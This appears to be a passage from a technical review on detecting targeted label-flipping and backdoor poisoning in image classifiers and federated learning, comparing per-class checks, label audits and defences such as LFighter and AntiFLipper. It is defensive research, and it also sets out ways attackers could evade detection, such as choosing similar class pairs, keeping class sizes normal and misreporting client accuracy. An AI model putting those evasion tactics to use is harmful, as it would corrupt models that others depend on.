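The smallest loss in one class that a check of overall accuracy can detect is K times the threshold for a drop in accuracy, where K is the number of classes, so it soon exceeds 100 points as K grows. The class-level checks don't have that factor of K. Their power depends mainly on the number of test images in the class, and correcting for more comparisons reduces it relatively little. The 62-point loss of recall in Zhao and Lao's ImageNet attack is almost four times the smallest loss that a recall check can detect.

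These figures are for an average class, but some classes vary much more. Zhuang and colleagues found that a single class's accuracy varied between training runs up to 4 times as much as overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, and up to 23 times as much on CIFAR-100. The most variable CIFAR-100 class therefore had a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, so its recall would have to fall by about 27 points to stand out, twice as much as for an average class.

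Checking each class separately is harder when the classes are similar. In *Fair Comparison*, Gwilliam, Teuscher and colleagues (2021) trained ten networks in the same way to distinguish 200 species of birds. The standard deviation of accuracy for a single species was about 4 points on average. On a larger dataset with 555 classes of birds, accuracy on some classes differed by 35 points between one network and another. These differences arose only by chance, even though the networks started from the same pretrained parameters. A developer who had trained only one clean model could easily mistake such a gap for an attack. Training several clean models would show which classes are this unstable, and the developer could set a higher threshold for those.

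### A conditional image generator

Overall scores can also hide targeted poisoning in models that produce images. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, trained generators that draw an image of whatever class the user asks for. Fifty clients jointly trained each generator. The malicious clients relabelled all their images of one class as another and gave those images five times the normal weight. On FEMNIST, which has 62 classes of handwritten characters, they relabelled 3s as 2s, so that a user who asked for a 2 would be more likely to get a 3. On MNIST they relabelled 3s as 8s, and on CIFAR-10 they relabelled cats as dogs.

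Shah and Ghosh measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower score is better.

| FID | No attack | 20% of clients malicious | All clients malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, all images | 28.4 | 28.8 | 30.1 |
| FEMNIST, target class | 31.7 | 56.1 | 89.4 |
| MNIST, all images | 9.1 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
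| MNIST, target class | 10.3 | 23.0 | 39.8 |
| CIFAR-10, all images | 52.6 | 53.4 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, target class | 58.4 | 98.7 | 149.2 |

When a fifth of the clients were malicious, the score for all images rose by only 1 or 2%, while the score for the target class rose by about 70 to 120%. A developer who checked only the score for all images would probably have missed the attack.

Shah and Ghosh attribute this to dilution, because the damage to one class counts for only about 1/K of the overall score. Overall accuracy does work this way, but dilution doesn't fit these numbers very well. When all clients were malicious, the target-class score on CIFAR-10 rose by 90.8. Averaging that over ten classes would give an overall rise of 9.1, but the actual rise was 3.4. On FEMNIST, averaging over 62 classes would give a rise of 0.9, but the actual rise was 1.7. In relative terms, the overall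 score rose by about 6% on both datasets, although FEMNIST has six times as many classes.

FID isn't an average of per-class scores, so there is no particular reason for the effect of one class's failure to shrink as 1/K. When computed on all the images together, FID also ignores labels. A 3 drawn in place of a 2 is still a realistic digit, and it worsens the overall score only because there are now too many 3s. Accuracy uses the labels, and it hides a class's failure only because that class has a small weight. The generator experiment therefore supports checking classes separately, but it is weak evidence about how concealment changes with K.

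### Whether scanning every pair drowns the signal

Shah and Ghosh accept that a defender who knew the target class could detect the attack. But the attacker chooses the classes, and Shah and Ghosh argue that if the defender has to monitor all K(K − 1) pairs, the noise in each pair overwhelms the signal. If that were also true of classifiers, checking the confusion matrix would not reveal the attack when there are a thousand classes.

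Correcting for the number of pairs seems to make little difference to whether the binomial test detects a large attack. If the developer knew which single pair to check, no correction would be needed. With an ordinary confusion rate of 2%, the alarm would then need 29 images on CIFAR-10, 6 on CIFAR-100 and 4 on ImageNet. Checking every pair raises those numbers to 37, 12 and 11. On ImageNet, searching 999,000 pairs instead of one therefore raises the threshold by seven images, out of 50 in the class. An attack that moved only six images would be missed because of the correction, but one that moved most of the class would still be detected.

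Checking many more pairs requires only a slightly higher threshold, because the probability of a large count falls quickly. At a rate of 2%, the chance of ten or more confusions among 50 images is about 1 in 20 million, and the chance of 11 or more is about 1 in 270 million. Raising the threshold by one image therefore offsets a more than tenfold increase in the number of pairs.

Generators might be different, but we can't tell from Shah and Ghosh's results because they don't measure the noise in each pair. Their formulas predict that, for weak attacks, the target class's images move away from the real ones only in proportion to the square of the attack's strength, so the damage comes before the warning. In the weakest CIFAR-10 attack, where five of the 50 clients flipped labels without the extra weight, the measured difference had already jumped from 0.5 to 54, although the generated dogs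 had not become any more like cats. Either the warning came before the damage, or two generators differ by that much even without an attack. Training a second clean generator and comparing it with the first would have shown which explanation was right.

The developer also needs only one score per class, rather than one per pair, to notice that the target class has deteriorated. For FEMNIST, that means 62 scores instead of 3,782. Because a generator can produce any number of images, the developer could also generate thousands of 2s and use a separate classifier to count how many look like 3s. Shah and Ghosh conclude that effective detectors will have to use statistics for each class.

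### A detector based on changes in each class

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) is a working detector of this kind for federated learning. After every round, ten randomly chosen clients each test the new shared model and the previous one on their own data. For each class, a client calculates the change in errors on images of that class and the change in errors that assign other images to it. This gives 2K numbers for K classes. If they look unusual compared with the changes in earlier rounds, the client votes to reject the new model, and the server discards it if enough clients agree.

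On FEMNIST, a single malicious client tried to make the model classify one whole class as another by sending an update large enough to replace the shared model. Clients that compared each model with the previous 20 caught every attack and rejected no honest models, but they missed every attack when they used only the previous ten. On CIFAR-10, where the attack affected only cars in front of striped backgrounds, clients using 20 earlier models again caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2 to 3% of honest models. A server checking alone on its own smaller dataset wrongly rejected 11 to 19% of honest models.

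The detector therefore worked at least as well with 62 classes as with ten, but the two attacks were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of K. Each attack also happened in a single round. An attacker who poisoned the model slowly might keep every change within the normal range. Clients could also run short of data with more classes. On CIFAR-10 each client had roughly 45 images per class, and with a thousand classes it would need about 45,000 images to have as many.

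Some of the checking clients may be malicious and could vote to keep a poisoned model or reject a clean one. The number of votes needed for rejection therefore has to be larger than the number of malicious clients but small enough for the honest ones to reach. Andreina and colleagues found that five to seven votes out of ten worked well on CIFAR-10. They also tested an attacker who adjusted the poisoned update until it passed the same check on the attacker's own data. When the clients and server both voted, they still caught all of these attacks, probably because the attacker couldn't see the honest clients' images.

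### False alarms without an attacker

A developer who doesn't correct for the number of classes will get many false alarms. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary ImageNet models with compressed ones, 30 of each kind. They tested whether each class's recall had changed by more or less than overall accuracy, and counted a class as affected if a difference that large would arise by chance at most 5% of the time. Storing the models' parameters with less precision lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, but the test flagged 58 of the 1,000 classes. Chance alone should flag about 50 at that threshold, so most of the 58 may be false alarms.

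Other changes do real harm to some classes. When Hooker and colleagues removed half of a network's parameters, overall accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points and the test flagged 170 classes, far more than chance would explain. If a release included both such a change and an attack, the developer would have many damaged classes to investigate.

Even a change that improves the model overall can lower a class's recall enough to raise an alarm. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) trained ImageNet models with and without random cropping. Cropping raised overall accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1%, but on average 12.3% of classes got worse. Recall fell by 22 points for cassette players and by 21.2 for maillots, a kind of swimsuit. Both losses exceed the 16 points that would raise an alarm for an average ImageNet class, and both occurred in all 25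 comparisons between models, so they weren't due to chance.

Kirichenko and colleagues explain how cropping can have much the same effect as label flipping. A tight crop of a photograph labelled "car" may show only a wheel. The network learns to classify that image as "car", and then does the same with photographs from the "wheel" class. The confusion matrix would show wheels misclassified into a single class, "car", just as it would if someone had relabelled them.

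Most of the confusions that cropping made worse were between related classes. Kirichenko and colleagues examined the most affected classes and rated about 53% of the confusions as fine distinctions, such as frying pan and wok. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together, and 16% involved classes that are practically the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Only 10% were between unrelated classes, such as bath towel and pillow. An alarm for an unrelated pair is therefore more suspicious, although it doesn't prove an attack.

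Better test labels would remove many of the false alarms. Under the strongest cropping, 83 classes lost more than 4 points of accuracy when scored against ImageNet's original labels. When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any plausible label, only 37 classes lost that much, and none lost more than 11 points. They also recommend training another model with milder cropping. If a class's accuracy recovers when the developer changes only the cropping, poisoned labels are probably not the main cause.

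Targeted poisoning is also harder to detect between similar classes. If a clean model already confuses two classes 20% of the time, as it does with dogs and cats in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment, the pair test raises an alarm only when about 243 of 1,000 images are misclassified on CIFAR-10, 40 of 100 on CIFAR-100 and 28 of 50 on ImageNet. The attacker could therefore move up to 17 extra ImageNet images, a third of the source class, into the target class without setting off the alarm. If a clean model confused two classes half the time, the threshold would be 44 of the 50. An attacker who wants to stay hidden should choose such a pair, but may gain little from the mistake, as when sunglass is classified as sunglasses.

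### When the test labels are poisoned too

All these checks depend on correct test labels, but the test images often come from the same source as the training images. Dahme lists the files that split data into training and test sets as among the places most exposed to label flipping.

Suppose the poisoned model classifies every airplane as a bird, and a clean model classifies every airplane correctly. If a dishonest labelling contractor has relabelled a fraction q of the test airplanes as birds, the poisoned model's measured accuracy on the airplane images is q and the clean model's is 1 − q. When q is more than one half, the poisoned model scores higher. That would take just over 500 wrong test labels on CIFAR-10, but only 26 of the 50,000 on ImageNet.

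Recall is harder to manipulate than overall accuracy, because some test airplanes may still have the correct label. The poisoned model misclassifies all of those, so measured airplane recall is zero no matter how many others the contractor has relabelled. In Dahme's experiment, the attacker relabelled 26% of the training trucks. Relabelling the same share of the trucks in a test set with 39 of them would have left about 29 with the correct label, easily enough to show that the model no longer recognised trucks.

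The contractor could relabel every test airplane, but then the test set would contain no airplanes, which a simple count would reveal. Swapping the two labels throughout the data would be harder to notice. If every airplane were labelled "bird" and every bird "airplane" in both the training and test sets, the model would learn the swapped names and the confusion matrix would look normal, so someone would have to look at the pictures to discover the swap.

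In federated learning, a malicious client may also report results based on its own false labels. *AntiFLipper* (2025) analyses a defence that compares the accuracy each client reports with the accuracy expected for its mix of classes. While the shared model is still clean, a client that has relabelled its images will report lower accuracy than expected, because the model's predictions do not match the false labels. But according to the paper's formula, this shortfall shrinks as the model learns the planted mistake, so the client looks more honest as the attack succeeds. A client that holds most of the examples of a class can also distort the expected accuracy for that class and hide part of its shortfall.

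A small set of test images from an independent source would avoid these problems. With an ordinary confusion rate of 2% and the same correction for all pairs, a CIFAR-10 result would be suspicious if the model put two out of two images of one class into the same wrong class. The threshold would be four out of four on CIFAR-100 and five out of five on ImageNet. The developer would therefore need only 20, 400 or 5,000 independently labelled images, respectively, to detect a class whose images the model always puts into the same wrong class. Partial attacks and confusions between similar classes would require more.

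## What the attack leaves in the training data as classes multiply

The more classes a dataset has, the smaller the share of its labels an attacker must change to ruin one class. A developer who checks labels at random would have to check about 100 to have a good chance of finding a changed one in a dataset with ten classes, and about 10,000 in a dataset with a thousand. But if the attacker changes a fixed share of the whole dataset, extra classes make the attack easier to notice. Moving 1% of ImageNet's images into one class would make that class about 11 times as large.

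### Checking labels at random

If an attacker relabels a fraction f of the source class and all K classes are equal in size, f/K of all labels change. A developer who checks n random labels misses every changed one with probability (1 − f/K)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f/K) ≈ 3K/f

The table assumes that the attacker relabels 30% of one class.

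| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed | 1,500 | 150 | about 384 |
| Share of all labels | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Labels to check | about 100 | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |

Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to inspect every example in a large dataset. At five seconds per image, checking ImageNet's 1.28 million training labels would take about 1,800 hours, but checking a sample of 10,000 would take only 14. Detecting a smaller attack requires a larger sample. The 48 truck labels that Dahme changed were 0.5% of the data, so a developer would have had to check about 600 recordings to be likely to find one.

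One wrong label doesn't prove an attack, because ordinary datasets contain mistakes. ImageNet's organisers found 5 errors in 1,500 images they checked by hand. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 33 ordinary errors, along with about three planted ones. The best clue would be a repeated mistake, such as two airplanes labelled "bird", and about 80% of such samples would contain at least two planted labels.

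Sampling each class separately hardly reduces the work. After the attack, about 23% of the images labelled "bird" are airplanes, so a random sample of 12 of them has a 95% chance of including one. Taking 12 images from each of a thousand classes means checking 12,000. A developer who already suspects a particular target class needs to check only 12 images, regardless of K. Suspecting a source class helps less, because its missing images could be under any other label.

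### Counting the images in each class

Now suppose that the attacker changes 1% of all labels and gives every changed image the same new label.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed | 500 | 500 | about 12,800 |
| The same, in classes | one tenth | one | ten |
| Target class before | 5,000 | 500 | about 1,280 |
| Target class after | 5,500 | 1,000 | about 14,100 |

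Changing a share b of all labels to the target class multiplies that class's size by 1 + bK, where K is the number of classes. In both CIFAR datasets, all training classes are the same size, so even the 10% increase would show up in a count. ImageNet's classes normally have between 732 and 1,300 images, so one with 14,100 would be obvious. The source class can also reveal the attack. If all 500 changed labels in CIFAR-100 came from one class, that class would be empty.

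An attacker who only wants to ruin one ImageNet class doesn't need to change so many labels, though. Relabelling 30% of an average class as the smallest class would leave the source class with about 896 images and increase the target from 732 to about 1,116, both within ImageNet's normal range. On CIFAR-100, the attacker could keep the class counts unchanged by swapping equal numbers of labels between two classes, but this would double the number of wrong labels and damage a second class.

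### How many labels a backdoor needs

Class counts are more useful against attacks that need a certain number of changed labels, however small the classes are. FLIP, the backdoor attack that changes only labels, seems to be one such attack. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* gives FLIP's success rates for the same kind of network on three datasets.

| Labels changed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, in groups | Tiny-ImageNet |
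|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 13% | 12% | 11% |
| 300 | 32% | 30% | 32% |
| 500 | 49% | 36% | 56% |
| 1,500 | 82% | 95% | 57% |
| Images per class or group | 5,000 | 2,500 | 500 |

With 150 or 300 changed labels, the attack worked about equally well on all three datasets, although a CIFAR-10 class has ten times as many images as a Tiny-ImageNet class. If the attacker changed 500 labels, all to the target class, that class would grow by 10% on CIFAR-10 but double on Tiny-ImageNet.

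The CIFAR-100 attack used groups of classes because the individual classes are so small. The source was "large man-made outdoor things" and the target was "fruit and vegetables", so the model was probably choosing among 20 groups rather than 100 classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, the source was tarantulas and the target was American alligators. The 1,500 changed labels are three times the number of tarantula images, so at least 1,000 of them must have belonged to other classes.

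FLIP doesn't require the labels it changes to share an original class or a new class, but Dey and Islam found that they were heavily concentrated. In an attack meant to get dogs classified as cats, FLIP changed 1,500 labels, 1,416 of them on images of dogs and 1,499 of them to "cat". That left CIFAR-10 with about 6,500 images labelled "cat" and 3,600 labelled "dog", instead of 5,000 each, so a developer could find this attack by counting the labels in each class.

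*Label Poisoning is All You Need* also tried relabelling random trucks as deer. Changing 1,500 labels gave a success rate of 23%, and the attacker had to relabel all 5,000 trucks to reach 95%. Overall accuracy then fell from 92.4% to 83.0%, a drop of 9.4 points, which is close to the 10-point limit for one class in ten.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) argues that falsified labels are easier to detect if most of them come from the same class. Its attack chooses images by a pattern in the bottom-right corner, regardless of what they show, and changes their labels to "frog". On CIFAR-10, it selected 2 to 5% of the training images, spread fairly evenly across classes. An attacker who relabels airplanes as birds can't spread the changes across classes, because every relabeled image must be an airplane.

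However, the corner-pattern attack still gives every relabelled image the same target label. At 5% poisoning, the number of images labelled "frog" would rise from 5,000 to about 7,250. With a thousand classes, the same share would make the target class about 50 times its normal size. Mixing the source classes therefore wouldn't hide the attack from a developer who counts the images in each class.

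### How software looks for wrong labels

A developer can also use software to choose which labels to check. Most such programs compare each label with a model's predictions. A well-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, published along with a free program called cleanlab. It estimates how often images of each true class carry each label, in four steps:

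1. Split the data into parts, train a model on all but one part and predict the classes of the images in the remaining part. Repeat until every image has probabilities from a model that didn't train on it.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all images with its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. Count the image in a table under its given label and this likely true class. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the image out.
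4. Scale each row of the table so that its total equals the number of images with that label. The cells off the diagonal then estimate the number of wrong labels for each pair of classes.

Suppose an attacker has relabelled 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 airplanes as birds, and the model's probabilities exactly match the labels' frequencies. Every airplane then gets a probability of 0.7 for "airplane" and 0.3 for "bird". The threshold for "airplane" is 0.7. The images labelled "bird" are 5,000 real birds with a probability of 1 for "bird" and 1,500 airplanes with 0.3, so the threshold for "bird" is about 0.84. A relabelled airplane reaches the threshold for "airplane" but not the one for "bird", so the method correctly counts it as an airplane labelled "bird".

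Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label if the model's errors are small enough and each label is more likely on its own class than on any other. Here the second condition holds until the attacker relabels the last airplane. Then no image is labeled "airplane", so the method can't calculate a threshold for that class. Real models are less accurate than the proof assumes. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, the method found 86 to 88% of the wrong labels, and 67 to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong.

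Finding wrong labels doesn't always require training several models. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, got the best results in most settings by averaging one model's predictions on its own training images over all epochs. This can work because networks tend to learn the correct labels before they memorise the wrong ones. The methods' performance varied with the number of classes and the type of error.

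### More classes and fewer examples

These programs tend to raise more false alarms when there are more classes. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) tested cleanlab on data with 5% wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, cleanlab found 94% of the wrong labels, and 53% of its flags were correct. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes, it found 83%, and only 25% of its flags were correct. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

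Targeted poisoning makes this problem worse because it changes few labels. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) points out that when errors are rare, a few false alarms greatly reduce the share of flagged labels that are actually wrong. The ImageNet-100 results imply that cleanlab flagged about 13% of the correct labels. At that rate on the full ImageNet, it would flag about 165,000 correct labels along with some 320 of the 384 planted ones. A developer checking the flagged labels in random order would look at about 500 for each planted one they found.

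Counting the flags for each pair of classes would work much better. If the false alarms were evenly spread over ImageNet's 999,000 pairs, most pairs would have none, and 320 flags in one pair would stand out clearly. Extra classes help the developer here, as they do when the developer tests every pair in the confusion matrix.

But ordinary labelling problems aren't evenly spread. When Northcutt and colleagues applied their method to ImageNet's original training labels, it flagged 645 images labelled "projectile" as missiles and 539 labelled "tub" as bathtubs. The ten largest counts were all above 400, so an attack on 384 images wouldn't have been among them, though it would still look odd if it involved two unrelated classes. The flags were also unreliable. When people checked a sample of 500 flagged images, they found a wrong label, several possible labels or overlapping class definitions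 in only 58%.

Having few examples per class also limits how precisely the method can estimate error rates. Northcutt and colleagues note that if a class has only five images, the closest possible estimate of a 39% error rate is 40%. This hardly matters in CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per class. A more serious problem is that the model has fewer images from which to learn what each class looks like.

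Even so, developers may be able to tell which classes have the most wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) used a version of CIFAR-100 in which human annotators had mislabeled 40% of the images. Early in training, its estimates of the error rate in each class correlated with the true rates at 0.93 in one case and 0.84 in another. With only about 50 examples per class, the correlations were still 0.89 and 0.80.

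Individual errors were harder to find, especially between similar classes. After 40 epochs, one network revealed 54% of the wrong labels that named a class from a different group, but only 28% of those that named a class from the same group, such as one kind of tree labelled as another. The correct labels were also harder to work out. The method's first guess was right for 77 to 93% of wrong labels on a similar version of CIFAR-10, but for only 39 to 65% on CIFAR-100. A developer might therefore notice a problem with the target class without being able to identify the source class.

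### Tests on one pair of classes

Standard tests of these programs mislabel several classes at once, unlike an attack on one class. *Drainage* (2025) describes the usual way to create errors that depend on the class. On CIFAR-10, researchers relabel some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes, deer as horses and cats as dogs. On CIFAR-100, they relabel part of every class as the next class in its group. Relabelling 20% of each CIFAR-100 class produces 10,000 wrong labels, whereas relabelling 20% of a single class produces only 100.

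Dey and Islam's experiments come closer, because most of FLIP's changes affect one pair of classes. They used confident learning to choose about 3,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, deleted them, and retrained the model. The backdoor still worked on 51% of trucks and 67% of dogs, compared with 99.7% and 94.7% without deletions.

A simpler check worked better with the same number of deletions. It used DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, to turn each image into a list of numbers called features. For each class, it averaged the features of the images with that label, dropped the 20% furthest from the average and averaged the rest. It then flagged images that were closer to another class's average than to their own. This reduced the attack's success rate to 0.2% for trucks and about 26% for dogs.

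The choice of features mattered more than the choice of check. Dey and Islam also tried flagging images whose nearest neighbours had different labels. With features from the poisoned model, this check rated a changed dog label as more suspicious than a correct one only 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. With DINOv2's features, it did so 97% of the time. The poisoned model had adapted its features to fit the wrong labels, while DINOv2 had never trained on those labels, although it had probably seen many similar pictures.

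Deleting suspicious images can also waste a lot of good data. SPECTRE, a defence that uses the poisoned model's features to look for unusual images within each class, reduced the truck attack to 1% only by deleting 20% of every class. Deleting the same share of ImageNet would remove about 256,000 images, even if the attacker had changed only a few hundred labels.

Attackers can also choose images that the checks are likely to miss. Dey and Islam counted the images of one class that could be relabelled as another without differing in label from most of their neighbours. They found 265 such dogs for the label "cat" but no such trucks for "deer". When an attacker chose dogs to avoid the check based on class averages, that check found only 1.4% of the changed labels, while the check based on neighbours still found 58.5%. They tested only CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog and so probably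 has many more pairs like dogs and cats.

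## What the attack leaves in client updates and trained models

A client that relabels airplanes as birds pushes the weights for those two classes in directions that honest clients don't. A server that looks at each class's weights separately can often pick out such clients when there are ten classes, but the original tests of three methods of this kind used no more than ten. Other detectors search a finished model for a backdoor trigger. Some become more reliable but much slower when there are more classes to compare. Label flipping needs no trigger, so these detectors aren't well suited to finding models trained on flipped labels.

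### How a flipped label changes the weights

*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* explains the effect with a short calculation. The network's last layer has one unit per class, and each unit has a weight for every feature computed by the earlier layers. For a single training image, the gradient for a unit's weights is roughly the image's features multiplied by the unit's error, p − y, where p is the probability the network gives to that unit's class, and y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient.

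Suppose the network classifies a photograph of an airplane and assigns a probability of 0.7 to "airplane", 0.2 to "bird" and a total of 0.1 to the other eight classes.

| Unit | Error if the label is "airplane" | Error if the label is "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Bird | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| Other eight classes together | +0.1 | +0.1 |

An honest client moves the airplane weights towards the features of this photograph, and a malicious client moves them away. For the bird weights it is the other way round. The two clients' errors differ by exactly 1 on the airplane and bird units and are equal on the rest, however many classes there are. This difference stays the same during training. If the shared model gets better at recognising airplanes, the honest client's errors shrink towards 0, while the malicious client's grow towards 1 in size.

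The researchers checked this by training a network of about 11 million parameters on one client's CIFAR-10 data twice, first with correct labels and then with cats relabelled as dogs. The two full updates pointed in almost the same direction, only 0.41 degrees apart. For the last layer's cat and dog weights alone, the angle was 115 degrees, and the malicious update was nearly three times as large as the honest one. For the other eight classes' weights, the angle was 18 degrees. A server that compares whole updates could therefore easily miss this attack, even though it is obvious in the cat and dog rows of the last layer.

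With more classes, a smaller share of each client's images belongs to the source class, so the attack makes up less of the whole update. The attack should be diluted less in the source class's own weights, because images of other classes barely change those weights once the network rarely confuses those images with the source class. But each client would have fewer source-class images. When Tolpegin and colleagues split CIFAR-10 at random among 50 clients, most clients had between 80 and 120 images of a given class. With CIFAR-100 split the same way, most would have had between 4 and 16. Honest clients would then differ from one another much more, which makes a malicious one harder to pick out.

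### Looking for clusters one class at a time

Tolpegin and colleagues proposed a defence in 2020 that examines the weights for one class at a time. In each round, the server subtracts the shared model's parameters from each client's and keeps only the differences in the weights that feed the suspected source class's output unit. After many rounds, it standardises the differences so that each weight has a mean of zero and the same spread. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the updates vary most, and plots each update as a point along the top two. If some clients have flipped the labels of that class, their updates should form a separate cluster. One plot covers every possible target class, but a server that doesn't know the source class needs a plot for each of the K classes.

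The method worked on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with 2% to 20% of clients malicious. At 2%, one client in 50 was malicious, so about 19 of the 950 updates in the plot would have come from it. Those updates still formed a visibly separate cluster, even though the model changed over the 190 rounds combined in the plot. The method also doesn't require the server to have its own test data.

These plots are good evidence that the trace exists, but they don't show how often a server would accuse the wrong client. Tolpegin and colleagues judged the clusters by eye and published plots only for classes under attack. ImageNet has a thousand classes, too many for a person to check this way, so it would need an automatic rule strict enough not to raise false alarms among the 999 or so classes that nobody had attacked. The experiments also gave every client a similar mix of classes. If one client had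 mostly airplanes and another had none, their airplane weights would change differently even if both were honest.

### Letting the server choose the suspicious classes

The method in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, which later papers call LFighter, avoids the K separate plots. Each round, the server adds up the sizes of all clients' gradients for each class and takes the two classes with the largest totals as the likely source and target. It then sorts the clients into two groups by their gradients for those two classes.

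To decide which group is malicious, the server multiplies each group's share of the clients by a measure of how widely its gradients spread, then discards the group with the lower score. Malicious clients all push the model in the same direction, so their gradients tend to spread less, and the server can identify them even when they are half of all clients. However, the server always discards one of the two groups, so it loses honest updates when there is no attack.

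With 40% of clients relabelling dogs as cats in CIFAR-10, LFighter kept dog recall almost as steady during training as ordinary averaging did without an attack. With LFighter, the standard deviation of recall was 14% of its average with evenly distributed data and 15% with moderately uneven data. Ordinary averaging gave 26% and 28% under attack, and 13% and 14% without one.

Choosing the two classes seems to be the weak point when K is large. The server finds the right pair only if the source and target have larger gradients than all the other classes, but a class can also have large gradients because it is hard to learn. With 100 classes, there are 98 others that the server could pick by mistake, compared with eight when there are ten classes. If it picks the wrong pair, it sorts clients by weights that the attack has barely changed.

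LFighter uses a different procedure when each client has images of only one class. In a test on MNIST, ten of the 100 clients had images of the digit 7, and four of them relabelled those images as 1s. Their updates were close to those of the honest clients with real 1s. The server therefore looks for two groups whose largest gradients are for the same class and discards the smaller group. It also discards any client whose update doesn't resemble any other client's. That rule makes sense with ten clients per class, but with 100 clients and 100 classes, each class would have only about one client, and the server might discard nearly all of them.

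### Comparing clients' accuracy reports

In *AntiFLipper*, the server compares each client's reported accuracy with the accuracy expected from its mix of classes, as described earlier, and also checks whether the client's last-layer update points in an unusual direction compared with the median update. The server reduces the influence of clients that repeatedly look suspicious and can exclude them after six warnings, but it can exclude no more than 40% of all clients.

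The main CIFAR-10 experiment had 20 clients with moderately uneven data, eight of them malicious. AntiFLipper reduced the attack success rate from 32.8% to 3.2% and raised overall accuracy from 44.2% to 72.0%. It excluded all eight malicious clients, on average by round 15 of 100, without excluding any honest ones.

The malicious clients swapped the labels of all ten classes in pairs, such as airplanes with automobiles and birds with cats, and the success rate is an average over all ten. Anyone who checked overall accuracy would have noticed an attack this broad. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether AntiFLipper can detect an attack on a single class.

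According to the paper's formula, such an attack would be much harder to detect. Suppose the model recognises 70% of birds and mistakes 5% of airplanes for birds. If a client relabels all its airplanes as birds, its accuracy on those images is 5% instead of the expected 70%, a shortfall of 65 points. But the server compares the client's accuracy over all its images, so if airplanes are a tenth of them, the shortfall is only 6.5 points. With a hundred classes it would be 0.65 points, and with a thousand 0.065. The same dilution hides a failed class in a model's overall accuracy. The server also adjusts its trust in a client by the square of the difference from other clients, so each adjustment would be about a hundred times smaller with a hundred classes than with ten.

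There may be a fairly simple fix, because each client already reports how many of its images in each class the model got right. If 20 clients shared CIFAR-100 evenly, each would have 25 images per class. A malicious client would report on 50 images labelled with the target class, half of them mislabelled. With the same error rates as above, the model would be right on 37.5% of these instead of 70%, a gap of about five times the standard deviation expected by chance. A report for K classes takes 4 + 8K bytes, or 84 bytes for ten classes and about 8,000 for a thousand, far less than the 45-megabyte CIFAR-10 model.

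### When clients have different kinds of data

All these methods work less well when data are uneven, because honest clients then send unusual updates too. *AntiFLipper* includes a test with very uneven data and no attackers. When the server judged clients by their raw accuracy, it excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20 honest clients, mostly because some had more images of difficult classes than others. Adjusting for each client's mix of classes reduced the average to zero.

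The paper also tested LFighter with 40% of clients malicious. LFighter found all of them when the data were even, 46% when they were moderately uneven and 21% when they were very uneven. The result for moderately uneven data is much worse than the one LFighter's own paper reported for the same degree of unevenness, but one paper's attack relabelled dogs as cats and the other's swapped every class. LFighter's accuracy also varied a lot among the three runs, so it is hard to know which result is more typical.

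AntiFLipper also failed with very uneven data when malicious clients misreported their results. Over three runs, it found 23 of 24 malicious clients when they honestly reported results for their flipped labels, but only one of the 24 when they reported results for their original labels instead. In the second case, the model was no more accurate than without a defence. The malicious clients held most of the images of some classes, so their reports largely determined the accuracy the server expected for those classes. Their updates didn't stand out either, because the honest clients' updates already differed so much from one another.

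None of these experiments had more than ten classes. Tolpegin and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and the two later papers used CIFAR-10 and MNIST. LFighter was also tested on film reviews labelled positive or negative. With a hundred classes, a few clients would more often hold most of the images of one class, so the problems with uneven data would probably get worse.

### Searching a finished model for a trigger

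Someone who downloads a finished model has no training data or client updates to inspect. Test accuracy won't reveal a backdoor either, because the model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. But the user can search for the trigger.

*Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) describes such a search. The user needs a small set of clean images from every class. For each pair of source and target classes, the search starts with no change to the source images and gradually builds a single pattern, stopping when adding it to all of them makes the model assign 80% to the target class. For most pairs, this takes a fairly large pattern. If an attacker has planted a backdoor for a pair, a much smaller one is enough, because the model already responds to the trigger.

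The user then has to decide whether the smallest pattern is suspiciously small. Xiang and colleagues give each pair a score of 1 divided by the size of its pattern, so a planted trigger produces a high score. They fit a curve to the scores that clean pairs would produce and calculate

p = 1 − G(r)^(K(K−1))

where r is the highest score and G(r) is the probability that a clean pair scores below it. The exponent accounts for the number of pairs searched. If p is below 5%, the user rejects the model.

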